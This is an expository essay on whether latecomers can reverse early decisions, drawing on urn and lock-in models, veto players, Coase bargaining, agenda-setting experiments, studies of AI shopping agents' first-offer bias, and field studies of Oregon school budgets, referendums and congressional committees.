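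Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, one extra red ball raises the expected share of red only to 51/101, or about 50.5 per cent. Raising it to 2/3 takes 50 extra red balls, which makes 100 red and 50 blue.

The late change takes fifty times as many balls but the same fraction of the urn, since one ball was half the contents at the start and 50 balls are half the contents later. A latecomer whose resources have grown in proportion to the urn can therefore raise a colour's share by as much as a founder could. Rapid growth after the early decision helps even more. If two equal groups each add 500 balls of their own colour to an urn of 100 red and 50 blue, the red share falls from 67 to 52 per cent. Red still leads by 50 balls, but that is now a small part of the total.

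*Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) corrects a common reading of the urn by pointing out that the chance of drawing red depends on how many balls of each colour have come out so far, not on their order. Three reds followed by a blue leave the urn in the same state as a blue followed by three reds. A latecomer in this model therefore only has to match a number, and never has to undo the sequence of events that produced it. Page doubts that most history is so simple, because historians care a great deal about sequence.

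Page also shows that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for early events to affect the long run. In one of his examples, both colours have increasing returns, but one multiplies so much faster that it eventually takes over the urn regardless of the early draws. In another, each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, much as one side's political success may provoke the other to organise, and the two colours always end up with equal shares. If this urn starts with two red balls and one blue, red's expected lead falls from one ball to a fiftieth of a ball by the time the urn holds 101.

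Page thinks historical analysts neglect the Ergodic Theorem, which makes it harder to argue that an early decision matters forever. If a process has a finite number of possible states, fixed probabilities of moving between them, and some route from every state to every other, its long-run distribution of outcomes is the same wherever it starts. Anyone who claims permanent lock-in therefore has to explain which of these conditions fails. But the theorem puts no limit on how long the process takes to reach that distribution, and Page accepts that the long run may be too far away to be useful as a prediction.

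### Lock-in and large subsidies

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) presents a model in which an early lead becomes permanent. People arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and each technology becomes more valuable to newcomers as more people adopt it.

Suppose a natural preference is worth 10 and each earlier adopter adds 1. While the two technologies have similar numbers of adopters, everyone follows their own preference, and the lead rises and falls as if by coin tosses. Once A is more than 10 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and its lead grows with every arrival. One technology or the other gains a lead that large after 121 arrivals on average, and it may not be the better one.

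Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily change the result. The payment needed to get someone to choose B grows with A's lead. When A leads by 20, someone who prefers B needs just over 10. When A leads by 200, the same person needs just over 190, and someone who prefers A needs just over 210. Closing a larger gap also means paying more people, so doubling a large lead roughly quadruples the total cost.

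In his earlier paper, Arthur adds that small subsidies fail after lock-in, but large ones will swing the market and drive out the dominant technology. Each person who switches makes the rival technology more attractive to the next, so the payments shrink as the gap closes and can stop once the rival is far enough ahead. In this model, a latecomer with enough money can therefore reverse lock-in, though doing so is expensive. Lock-in may not happen at all if the benefits of adoption level off, because both technologies can then share the market.

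Governments can also change course by coordinating a switch. Arthur imagines an island where all drivers have settled on one side of the road. Paying a few of them to switch would achieve nothing, but a government can order everyone to switch at once. Pierson gives Britain's move to the metric system as a real case, but cautions that its switching costs were fairly low. He thinks politicians will seldom make switches with high costs, because they bear the costs now and their successors usually get the benefits.

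Pierson argues that people who hold political authority can use it to rewrite rules in ways that increase their power, so a small early difference in political resources can widen over time. If it does, a latecomer may never become equal, and the question of what an equal latecomer can reverse would arise only for groups that had escaped the worst effects of being late.

### A veto over what others have already decided

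Suppose a latecomer does catch up with the early group, and each can now veto changes. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, uses the number and positions of veto players to explain how easily a political system can change its policies. Suppose also that, on a scale from 0 to 100, the early group prefers a rule at 80 and the latecomer prefers one at 20. Any move from a rule between 20 and 80 makes one group worse off, and that group will block it. If the early group set the rule at 80 before the latecomer had a veto, the rule stays at 80.

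As in the fisheries case, the veto comes too late to protect the rule that was in force before the decision, so it gives the latecomer a strong position on new questions but very little power over old ones. Tsebelis argues more generally that whether a political system should resist change depends on whether one likes the status quo.

The range of deadlocked rules depends on the distance between the veto players. If the latecomer's favourite rule were 60, only rules between 60 and 80 would be stuck. Adding a third veto player at 50 to the original two would make no difference, because that player would never be the only one to block a change. Tsebelis calls such a player absorbed.

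Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, argues that change also becomes harder when the members of each veto player agree more closely. Different majorities can form in a legislature, so it may accept a small change where a single person with a similar position would accept none. Tsebelis uses this to explain why President Clinton's ambitious health-care plan failed while small changes were possible later.

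A change of procedure can also remove a veto. When President Mitterrand of France refused to sign ordinances that a right-wing majority wanted, the majority introduced the same measures in parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Similarly, the Single European Act of 1987 brought qualified majority voting to the Council of Ministers, where governments had normally decided by unanimity. According to Tsebelis, the members then introduced hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed the single market within five years.

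A latecomer that wants to change old rules may therefore do better by abolishing vetoes than by gaining one, although existing veto holders have to agree. Deadlock can give them a reason to agree. Tsebelis expects that where a political system cannot produce change, the government or the whole regime may fall, or judges and officials may start making policy.

### Paying for change

Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) suggests that a latecomer can get past a veto more directly, by buying the early group's consent. Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, people will trade until they reach the arrangement that is worth most to them jointly, whoever holds the legal right at the start.

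Suppose each group's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one that group prefers. With the rule at 80, the early group loses nothing and the latecomer, which prefers 20, loses 3,600. Moving the rule to 50 raises the early group's loss to 900 and cuts the latecomer's by 2,700, to 900. Any payment between 900 and 2,700 from the latecomer to the early group would then leave both better off, so the rule need not stay at 80 even if both groups have a veto.

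| | Early group | Latecomer |
|---|---|---|
| The rule stays at 80 | 0 | −3,600 |
| The groups agree on 50 as equals from the start | −900 | −900 |
| The latecomer pays 900 to move the rule to 50 | 0 | −1,800 |
| The latecomer pays 1,800 to move the rule to 50 | 900 | −2,700 |

A payment of 1,800 splits the gain from the deal evenly. Whatever the price, the rule ends up at 50, so none of the early gap in policy remains. But the latecomer is at least 900 worse off than if the groups had agreed on 50 as equals from the start, and the early group is at least 900 better off.

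The comparison assumes that an equal first negotiation would have produced 50 without any payment. That is plausible if failing to agree would have hurt both groups about equally. If the rule would have been 80 without a deal, the latecomer would have had to pay even in the first negotiation.

A latecomer can also buy part of the change, and the first part requires the least compensation. If the rule moves from 80 to 65, the early group loses 225 and the latecomer gains 1,575. If it then moves from 65 to 50, the early group loses another 675 and the latecomer gains another 1,125. This pattern arises because losses are squared. If each group lost one unit for every point of distance, one side would lose as much from any move as the other gained, leaving no profitable deal. Coase's argument therefore helps a latecomer only when the change matters more to it than to the early group.

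The latecomer must also be able to afford the price. With 10,000, it can easily pay 900 to change one rule, but changing eleven such rules would cost at least 9,900. Economic growth makes the purchase easier if the losses stay the same size while both groups get richer. But a richer early group needs the money less and may demand more. If it cares about the rule for moral or religious reasons, it may refuse to sell at any price.

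Bargaining over policy usually takes time and effort, and it is easier for some people than for others. Holcombe describes political elites as people who can negotiate easily with one another and who make deals that benefit themselves, often at other people's expense. A latecomer that joins this circle can bargain as Coase imagined. A large, scattered population may have just as much total wealth but be unable to make an offer, because its members would first have to agree on what to offer and who should pay.

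### Promises by the powerful

Daron Acemoglu, in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), explained why deals over political power can fail even when both sides would gain. Courts enforce ordinary contracts, but no higher authority can make those who control the state keep their promises, so they cannot easily commit to a deal.

Suppose the early group can change the rule alone at any time, and the latecomer offers 1,800 to move it to 50, a deal both groups want. If the latecomer pays first, the early group can take the money and return the rule to 80, leaving the latecomer with a total loss of 5,400. The early group could rule out a reversal by handing over control of the rule before receiving the money, but the latecomer would then have no reason to pay.

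Mutual vetoes solve part of this problem, because once the rule is at 50, the early group cannot restore 80 without the latecomer's consent. Only the payment still needs protection, and a trusted third party could hold the money until the rule changes. Mutual vetoes can therefore make it easier for a latecomer to buy a reversal, even though they prevent the latecomer from reversing the decision without paying.

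Regular payments can also enforce the agreement without a court. Suppose the losses recur every year, and the latecomer pays 1,800 in each year that the rule is 50. The early group then makes 900 a year. It could make 1,800 once by cheating, but nothing afterwards, so it will keep its word if it values next year's income at least half as much as this year's.

This solution is less reliable when power shifts quickly. If the early group expects to lose control soon, it knows that the latecomer may then stop paying. The latecomer would like to promise to keep paying, but its growing power makes the promise hard to believe. In game-theoretic models of war and coups, a fast enough shift can leave no peaceful division that both sides would keep respecting, so they fight even though fighting makes both poorer.

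The side that starts without power sometimes gains when the powerful cannot make believable promises. In a model in Osborne's *Models in Political Economy* (2025), the rich control the distribution of wealth, and the poor can revolt successfully only in certain periods. If those periods are rare, the poor have little reason to trust promises of future payments, which the rich could stop once the danger had passed. In one equilibrium, the rich therefore give the poor permanent control when a revolt becomes possible, because a smaller concession would not be believable. This lasting reversal also requires a period in which the poor can threaten serious damage, since a revolt in this model destroys some of the wealth.

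*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory test of the commitment problem. Participants generally reached better joint outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, including when this required redistributing political power. The result supports Acemoglu's explanation of why deals fail and suggests that better enforcement could make reversals easier to buy.

### The value of waiting

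So far, being late has mostly been a disadvantage, but latecomers often know more than the people who decided early. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the benefits are uncertain and the development can't be undone. They showed that leaving the area alone has extra value because it keeps the choice open until better information arrives. This value, which economists call option value, exists even for someone who does not mind risk.

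Suppose a new rule is equally likely to be worth 100 or −60 to a group, and the group will learn which in a year. Adopting the rule now is worth 20 on average. If the group waits, it can adopt the rule if it turns out to be good and reject it otherwise, so waiting is worth 50 on average, or 40 if the delay itself reduces that value by 10.

Suppose the group can adopt the rule immediately and repeal it after a year at a cost of *c*. Ignoring any harm during that year, this plan is worth 50 − *c*/2, so it beats waiting only if *c* is less than 20. A high cost of reversal therefore gives a group that could move early a reason to wait, because barriers that would protect its decision from latecomers would also stop it from correcting its own mistakes.

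By the same reasoning, uncertainty can remove the first mover's advantage in Stackelberg's model. Suppose the number 120 in the price formula is only an average, and the true number is equally likely to be 75 or 165. A firm that commits to an output of 60 before learning the true number still earns 1,800 on average. Its rival, which chooses after learning both the commitment and the true number, averages about 1,406 instead of 900. If both firms wait for the information and then choose at the same time, each averages 1,825, so neither gains by committing early if it expects the other to wait.

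That condition matters because a firm that waits while its rival commits still does worse than the rival. Waiting can also rule out bargains that are possible only while nobody knows who will gain from them.

### Delay as a use of influence

A group can also delay a decision to tie up its rival's resources. *Delay as Agenda Setting* (Anton and Yao, 2021) studies two players with equal amounts of influence, such as time or attention, which neither can save for later. Two unrelated proposals, X and Y, come up over two periods, and a proposal that does not pass in the first returns in the second. Both players want Y, but only player B wants X. Player A cares mainly about Y, and player B mainly about X.

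If Y comes up first, B may oppose it despite wanting it to pass, because as long as Y is unresolved, A will spend most of its influence on Y and have little left for opposing X. Anton and Yao call this pinning. If X comes up first, A may support it despite disliking it, because B will then be free to help with Y. They call this focusing, and point out that it lets the players trade favours without relying on each other's promises.

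In their numerical example, each proposal passes with probability 0.2 if nobody tries to influence it, and each player can raise or lower that probability by up to 0.1. A gains 1 if Y passes and loses 0.075 if X passes, while B gains 1 if X passes and 0.075 if Y passes. When X comes first, A supports it rather than opposing it, which raises its chance of passing in the first period from 0.2 to 0.4. B's expected payoff is then about 30 per cent higher than if A had opposed X, and A's is a few per cent higher.

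If the values are the same but Y comes first, B pins A. B opposes Y, which cuts Y's chance of passing in the first period from 0.4 to 0.2. Although the players have equal influence throughout, B's expected payoff rises by about 3 per cent while A's falls by about a quarter.

An early group could use pinning to protect an old decision. It would keep open another question that the latecomer cares about more, leaving the latecomer less time and effort for reversing the decision. But Anton and Yao find that pinning is worthwhile only when the players differ enough in which proposal they consider more important. Pinning also requires influence that people lose if they don't use it, so a latecomer that can save money, or hire more staff to work on both questions, would be harder to pin.

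Anton and Yao see elements of pinning in Richard Nixon's proposal for national health insurance in early 1974. The Democrats had long wanted such a law, but pursuing it would have drawn attention from Watergate, the scandal that eventually ended Nixon's presidency, and probably delayed congressional action on the scandal. Senator Edward Kennedy, the leading Democratic supporter of national health insurance, did not back the plan, and it failed. His decision not to back it reportedly became his biggest regret.

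## Laboratory experiments on proposing and moving first

When an experimenter randomly chooses which of several equal players proposes or moves first, any lasting difference in what they earn must be due to who went first. In most of the experiments below, going first is an advantage, but human players usually gain less from it than theory predicts.

### A flying club and its agenda

*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes how a large flying club chose which aircraft to own. The economist Charles Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine were members who had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly and were to decide by majority vote at one meeting. Plott and Levine arranged the decision as a series of questions,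 each of which ruled out some of the remaining fleets, and the club chose the kind of fleet the two men wanted.

The method works on voters who judge each group of options by a simple rule, such as voting for the group that contains their favourite. Suppose three members choose between fleets A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second C, B, A, and the third B, A, C. Fleet B would beat either of the others by two votes to one. But if the first vote is on whether to choose B, the first two members vote against it because it is not their favourite, and A then beats C. If the first vote is on C instead, the members reject C and then choose B over A.

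A single member can defeat this agenda by looking ahead. The second member likes A least and can see that ruling out B will lead to A. By voting for B at the start, that member gets their second choice instead of their third. The agenda's power therefore depends on how people actually vote, which cannot be determined from theory alone.

One club meeting cannot show whether the agenda determined the outcome, since nobody knows what the members would have chosen under another agenda, so Plott and Levine also ran committees in the laboratory. They concluded that in some range of circumstances, a person appears able to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but that the limits of that range were still unknown. They also published their findings in a law review in 1977, but both articles come from one working paper, Levine and Plott (1975), so they count as one body of evidence.

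### Setters who have to bargain

The economist William Niskanen assumed that government bureaus propose whatever they like best among the options the legislature would pass, as the setter does with voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Eavey and Miller (1983) tested this assumption in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* and found that a monopoly on the agenda let its holder bargain with the voters, but not impose her favourite among the winning options.

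The earlier budget example suggests why. The median voter is no better off with the setter's 80 than with the fallback of 20, so refusing leaves that voter no worse off, while the setter loses 60 points. A voter willing to refuse can hold out for a budget closer to their own favourite, 50.

In *Sources of Bureaucratic Influence*, Altfeld and Miller (1984) varied expertise and agenda control separately in the same setting. They found that a monopoly on either information or the agenda could draw a committee away from the choice its majority would otherwise have made. This matters for a latecomer because money can buy expertise more easily than a place on the agenda.

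People who control different parts of an agenda may trade with each other. In *Subcommittee Agenda Control*, Eavey and Miller (1995) compared a theory in which each setter acts only within her own jurisdiction with one in which setters exchange favours across jurisdictions. Their subjects bargained across jurisdictions. A latecomer that controls one agenda may therefore have something to offer the group that controls another.

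Some experiments support formal theory more strongly. In *Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules*, Kormendi and Plott (1980) studied five-member committees under ordinary majority rule and under a closed rule, which restricts what members can propose. The core predicted the committees' choices fairly well under both rules. The core is the set of outcomes that no group with the power to change them would agree to replace. If one member can block proposals, fewer groups have that power, so the core can grow but not shrink, and outcomes that a majority could otherwise have overturned may become stable.

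Control over the order of votes can be valuable even to a chair who cannot choose the proposals. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had committees vote on a known series of proposals. Members traded votes in ways that favoured the early proposals. Chairs who could set the order arranged it to suit themselves, but the other members punished them only weakly, partly because chairs returned support more often than other members did.

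### Dividing thirty dollars

*Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2003) measured how much a proposer gains. Three people had to divide $30 by majority vote. Each typed in a proposal, and the computer picked one at random for a vote, with no amendments. If it failed, everyone proposed again. Each person was paid for one of ten such rounds of bargaining, chosen at random, and the experimenters kept reshuffling the groups to prevent lasting alliances. The basic version had 27 first-time participants and 12 who had played before, all recruited at Ohio State University.

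In the theory they tested, the Baron–Ferejohn model, everyone has the same chance of proposing after a rejection, so each player expects $10 on average. A player who is offered $10 therefore gains nothing by refusing. The proposer needs only one partner, so she should offer $10 to one player and nothing to the other, and keep $20. In a second version, the money halved after each rejection, so refusing was worth only $5 and the proposer should have kept $25.

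| Proposer's average share of the money | Theory | New players | Experienced players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay costs nothing | 67% | 49% | 55% |
| Money halves after each rejection | 83% | 50% | 59% |

An equal split would give the proposer 33 per cent, so she clearly gained from proposing. In the basic version, new players got about half of the gain that theory predicts, and experienced players got about two thirds of it.

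Voters kept the proposer's share down. When delay cost nothing, they rejected nearly every offer below a third of the money and many between a third and a half. Given these votes, a purely selfish proposer would have done best by keeping 50 to 55 per cent, which is about what proposers kept. Voters decided almost entirely on the basis of their own share, with little regard for the person who got least.

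The third player usually got nothing. Across three versions in which delay cost nothing, experienced proposers kept an average of 52 per cent in the deals that passed, the better-paid of the other two players received 45 per cent, and the third player received about 3 per cent, or 90 cents. The proposer earned only about $2 more than her partner, but the partner earned over $12 more than the third player. For a latecomer, joining the coalition that makes the decision may therefore matter far more than writing the proposal.

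Short experiments may also understate the proposer's power. When delay was costly, new players raised the share they proposed for themselves from 45 to 55 per cent over the session, and experienced players raised theirs from 58 to 62. Given how the others voted, the most profitable share was about 64 per cent. No such trend appeared when delay cost nothing.

Two further versions gave the three players 45, 45 and 9 votes. Any two players still made a majority, so the player with 9 votes was as useful a partner as either of the others. Gamson's Law, a rival theory, predicts that partners divide the money in proportion to their votes, so a player with 45 votes would team up with the player who has 9 and take 83 per cent. But in the experiment, when everyone had the same chance of proposing, experienced players with 45 votes asked for 53 per cent and those with 9 asked for 52.

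In the other unequal version, the chance of proposing rose with the number of votes, so players with 45 votes proposed more often and therefore tended to have larger shares in winning coalitions. In theory, the small player makes up for this by being a partner more often, so all three still expect a third on average. Experienced players with 45 votes did include the small player more often, in 77 per cent of their proposals compared with 47 per cent for the other large player.

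Fréchette and colleagues then analysed their results with the method researchers use for real governments, comparing the votes and shares of members of the winning coalitions. More votes seemed to bring larger shares. Simulated players who exactly followed the Baron–Ferejohn model produced the same pattern, even though extra votes bring no extra money on average in that model. An outside observer can therefore easily mistake gains from the right to propose for gains from a group's size.

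In theory, a high chance of proposing can hurt a player, because others may avoid such a partner. *Recognition Probability in Legislative Bargaining* reports that a higher chance helped people in every version of the experiment except one in which the experimenters automated the second of two rounds. It attributes this benefit to proposers, who often preferred the partner with the higher chance, the reverse of what happened with the small player above. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2005), in *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining*, compared two sets of bargaining rules and found that changing the rules altered behaviour less than theory predicts.

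### Firms that commit first

Refusal also limits the advantage of moving first in a market. In *Stackelberg Beats Cournot* (2001), Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann had pairs of players act as firms choosing how much to produce. In some markets both chose at once, and in others the second player saw the first's choice before choosing. Total output was higher when they moved in turn, as Stackelberg's model predicts. But the players departed considerably from the model's exact predictions, and the researchers attributed this to players' dislike of being worse off than their rivals.

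A follower can act on that dislike without losing much. In the earlier Stackelberg example, a follower that produces 40 instead of 30 gives up only 100 of its 900 in profit but cuts the leader's profit from 1,800 to 1,200. By committing early, the leader then earns less than it would have if both had chosen at once.

In these markets, the experimenter decides who leads. In a later experiment, Huck, Müller and Normann let each firm choose whether to produce in the first period or wait for the second. Theory predicts that one firm will lead and the other will follow, but Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005) report that only 5.4 per cent of the observations fitted that prediction. In about half, one of three other things happened: the firms produced the same amounts as if they had chosen simultaneously, they colluded on equal terms, or the second firm punished the first for trying to lead.

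Equal players, then, seldom accept moving second when they can avoid it. The applicants to the European Economic Community could not avoid it, because they had no vote on fisheries policy until they joined. The later experiment suggests that a stable early advantage may require some barrier that keeps the other side from moving early too, but it provides less evidence about groups that have already faced such a barrier.

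### Songs with a false lead

The experiments so far end soon after the decision, so they cannot show whether an early advantage lasts. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts came closer in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), which used a music website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, and their downloads served as a measure of each song's quality. Others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group into eight separate "worlds", each starting with no downloads.

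The worlds had the same songs and the same kind of listeners, but different songs became hits. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, while those in between could end up almost anywhere. One song ranked 26th in quality came first in one world and 40th in another.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts let a real popularity ranking of songs form and then reversed it, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. New visitors saw the false numbers, and their own downloads added to them. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. Visitors to the sites with false numbers also downloaded fewer songs overall.

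The recovery of the best songs is good evidence that an early lead can fade without anyone working to remove it. Listeners could hear for themselves that a low-ranked song was good, whereas nothing in the urn model pulls the shares back towards any particular value. But a latecomer with the same resources as its rivals is like a song of equal quality, and in the first experiment chance mattered most among songs that were neither much better nor much worse than the rest.

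### AI agents that take the first offer

Researchers can run whole markets repeatedly by using language models as buyers and sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one such market, built at Microsoft. Each customer had an AI agent that searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them and paid for an order. Each business had an agent that answered questions and sent proposals. The customers wanted either Mexican food or a contractor, and all the data were synthetic. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the smaller ones had 33 customers and 99 businesses.

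A customer was satisfied only if the order included every item and amenity requested. The customer's gain was then twice the average price of those items, minus the price paid. For example, if a customer wants live music and a dish that costs $11 on average, paying $9 at a restaurant that offers both leaves a gain of $13. Paying $9 for the same dish at a restaurant without music leaves a loss of $9. The best choice is therefore always the cheapest business that meets every requirement, regardless of which replies first.

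The agents often failed to make that choice. All the models showed a severe bias towards the first proposal they received, which gave response speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models. A business with a better offer could lose just because its message arrived later, even though the market's rules allowed the customer's agent to wait.

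When Bansal and colleagues gave agents a hundred search results instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may not reflect its full ability. The researchers suggest that agents with more options contact more unsuitable businesses, receive poor proposals early and accept them. When a perfect search supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result.

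These models are more than a year old, but researchers still found order effects in 2026. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested five models on picking a tool, such as a weather service, from a public directory. When two listings were identical, the first one's share of the picks was about 72 percentage points higher. If an agent always picked one of the two, that is about 86 picks in 100 against 14. Claude, however, favoured the second listing. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how large a price difference a marketing phrase can offset, also reports that AI shoppers are strongly biased towards early options. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of AI booking agents, says that a model's preferences can't be determined until its choices stop depending on order.

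Moving first can also change the terms of a deal. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), AI traders posted offers to buy and sell. The first offer varied widely between runs, and traders on the same side had to improve on it to make a deal. Traders on the opposite side could open at any price, but their opening offers clustered around that first offer. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), GPT and Gemini models haggled over a camera. They generally agreed on a higher price when the seller opened at $550 than at $520, and the average price was lowest when the buyer made the first offer.

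In the $30 game, a proposer gains because the others fear exclusion. That fear cannot explain why an AI agent prefers the first of two identical listings. Claude prefers the second, which suggests that such a preference is a quirk of the model, and it should be easy to correct. *Advertising to Agents* recommends that directories shuffle their listings. This would give a late entrant the same chance as an early one without the late entrant spending more, but it would have to persuade whoever runs the directory to shuffle them.

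### Decades in an afternoon

The small stakes in these experiments are a less serious weakness than they may seem, because people also reject low offers in two-person bargaining experiments with much larger sums, as Fréchette and colleagues note. Long time spans are harder to reproduce, since a laboratory experiment seldom gives the second mover thirty years to catch up and try again. The experimenter also enforces every rule, so participants cannot seize the money, leave to form a rival committee, or rewrite the procedure for the next round.

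Reshuffling the groups also removes the loyalties that people build by deciding things together. Bottom, Eavey and Miller (1996), in *Getting to the Core*, let such loyalties form in groups with two agenda setters and two issues. The way coalitions formed and broke up fitted a norm of loyalty, by which members would not join a coalition that required them to vote against the interests of their earlier partners. Neither self-interest alone nor fairness to the whole group explained the results. A latecomer facing such a group may have to offer its members more than their current deal is worth to them, even if it arrives with equal resources and its own right to propose.

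## Field studies of legislatures, referendums, lobbying and markets

Outside the laboratory, people who lose a vote can hire lawyers, wait for an election or take the question to another body. Researchers can rarely choose who gets to make proposals, so the most useful field studies follow the same place or politician before and after one rule or post changed.

### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal tested their setter model on school budgets in Oregon, where school officials were the setters. If no proposal passed, the district got a fallback budget defined by the state constitution, which in many districts was too low to run the schools. Officials could hold more votes after a proposal failed, up to eight a year depending on the law at the time, but in some districts voters kept rejecting the proposals and the schools closed for several months.

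Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets in 1971. In 69 of them, voters passed the first proposal. Another 25 passed a budget on the second attempt, 13 on the third and four on the fourth, so every district eventually passed a budget that its officials had proposed.

Earlier estimates from the same research group had shown that the fallback budget helped explain what districts spent. A model that included it fitted the data significantly better than one in which the median voter got the budget they wanted. The officials' threat was strongest where the fallback was too low to keep the schools open. Below the amount needed to keep them open, the exact fallback made no difference because the schools would close anyway.

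Officials also gained from voters' ignorance. Suppose a school needs $300 per pupil to open, and the fallback if voters reject the budget is $400, made up of $100 in local money and $300 in state aid. Voters who notice only half of the state aid think the fallback is $250, so they vote as if rejecting the budget would close the school. Ladha and colleagues found that ignorance of state grants led to important increases in spending. A wealthy opponent could reduce this part of the officials' advantage by paying for publicity.

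The officials were less skilful than the setter in the model, who has full information and wins every vote narrowly. They lost 42 of their 111 first votes. Some of those defeats may have been deliberate gambles, because a setter who is unsure about turnout does best to start with a high proposal and lower it if it fails. But Ladha and colleagues found no sign that officials learned from the vote count when a proposal failed.

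Comparing districts has a weakness because the fallback depended partly on spending in 1916. Districts with low fallbacks may have differed from the others in many ways, such as how fast they had grown since then, and their voters might have wanted larger budgets regardless of the fallback.

Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, avoided much of this problem by using a change in the law. Before 1987, the fallback was often zero or very low. From 1987 through 1990, a "safety net" raised it to at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran and colleagues found that the change sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

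The Oregon case is the cleanest field test of the setter model because the fallback changed for reasons outside any one district's control, while officials still had a monopoly on proposals and voters still voted on them. The change weakened officials without anyone having to outspend or replace them. The law applied across the state, so the test was not an experiment, and other changes in Oregon in the late 1980s could have affected the results.

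The safety net did more to stop new increases than to reverse old ones. In the earlier example, a fallback of 20 let the setter raise the budget to 80 when the median voter wanted 50. If a new law makes last year's budget the fallback, voters can safely refuse 85, but they cannot return to 50 unless the setter proposes it. Inflation would help them a little, because the guarantee was in dollars. At 5 per cent inflation, a budget frozen for three years loses about 14 per cent of its purchasing power.

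Oregon's voters could also act through the initiative, which lets citizens put their own question on the ballot. In 1990 they passed Measure 5, a tax limit that transformed school funding in the state. In 1996 about 52 per cent of voters backed a similar limit, Measure 47, according to Education Week (1996). School officials did not control the wording of either measure. But Measure 47 also reduced funding for police and fire departments, so voters could not use it to cut school budgets alone.

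Agenda control also seems to matter more in some places than in others. In *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987) studied 544 New York State school districts, 142 of which failed to pass their budget at the first vote. Large districts behaved more like the setter in the model, while small districts proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. The researchers had expected more ambitious officials to work in larger districts, but noted that larger districts might also have voters with more varied opinions.

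### Trying again after a narrow defeat

School officials in Oregon could return to the voters within months. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, asked how often such repeat attempts succeed. They studied 1,640 local referendums on buying and preserving open land, held in 1,031 American municipalities between 1988 and 2012.

Towns that vote heavily for conservation differ from towns that vote heavily against it, so the researchers compared towns where the first referendum barely passed with towns where it barely failed. The result of such a close vote is nearly a matter of luck. Towns where the first referendum barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums on average than towns where it barely passed, and to pass about 0.28 more. Second attempts succeeded about half the time.

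Gill and colleagues conclude that voters often reverse an initial defeat. In their data, a town that barely passed its first referendum started one passed referendum ahead of a town that barely rejected its first. The second town made up 0.28 of that lead on average, which left a gap of 0.72. Some towns had little time to hold later referendums before the data ended, so the gap may have kept shrinking.

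People who tried again in these towns were usually seeking a first approval. Undoing an approval would be harder, since a town that has bought a farm and promised to preserve it cannot easily return the money to its taxpayers. The study is therefore better evidence about groups whose proposals lost than about latecomers who want to reverse an approval someone else won.

Agenda-setters who control the date of a referendum have a further advantage, which they can use without changing the proposal or anyone's opinion of it. Gill and colleagues cite research by Meredith (2009), who found that these agenda-setters schedule referendums for days when other races on the ballot will bring out their supporters. However, Gill and colleagues found no systematic pattern in how advocates changed the date, amount or method of financing when they lost and tried again. Voters did seem to respond well to the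 changes.

### What committee chairs gain

In the United States Congress, committees decide which bills go forward, and politicians compete for seats on the important ones. Seats on the Appropriations Committees, which write the spending bills, look especially valuable. In two Congresses in the late 2000s, senators on Appropriations obtained more than twice as much money in earmarks (funds for specific local projects) as other senators. LSE's *In Congress committees are still at the center of pork barrel politics* gives a similar figure for the House, where members on Appropriations obtained about 150 per cent more earmark money than other members, after allowing for several other differences between them.

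Berry and Fowler (2015), in *Cardinals or Clerics?*, doubted that the seats were the cause. They found that senators who joined Appropriations between the two Congresses had been getting about as much as the committee's members before they joined. Berry and Fowler then used decades of federal spending data to compare what each legislator obtained before and after changing committees. Neither a seat on Appropriations nor a seat on a subcommittee produced a detectable gain, even in the programmes that the subcommittee oversaw.

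The exceptions were the chairs and ranking minority members of the Appropriations subcommittees, known in Congress as "cardinals". They brought significantly more money to their constituents, but only from programmes within their own subcommittee's jurisdiction.

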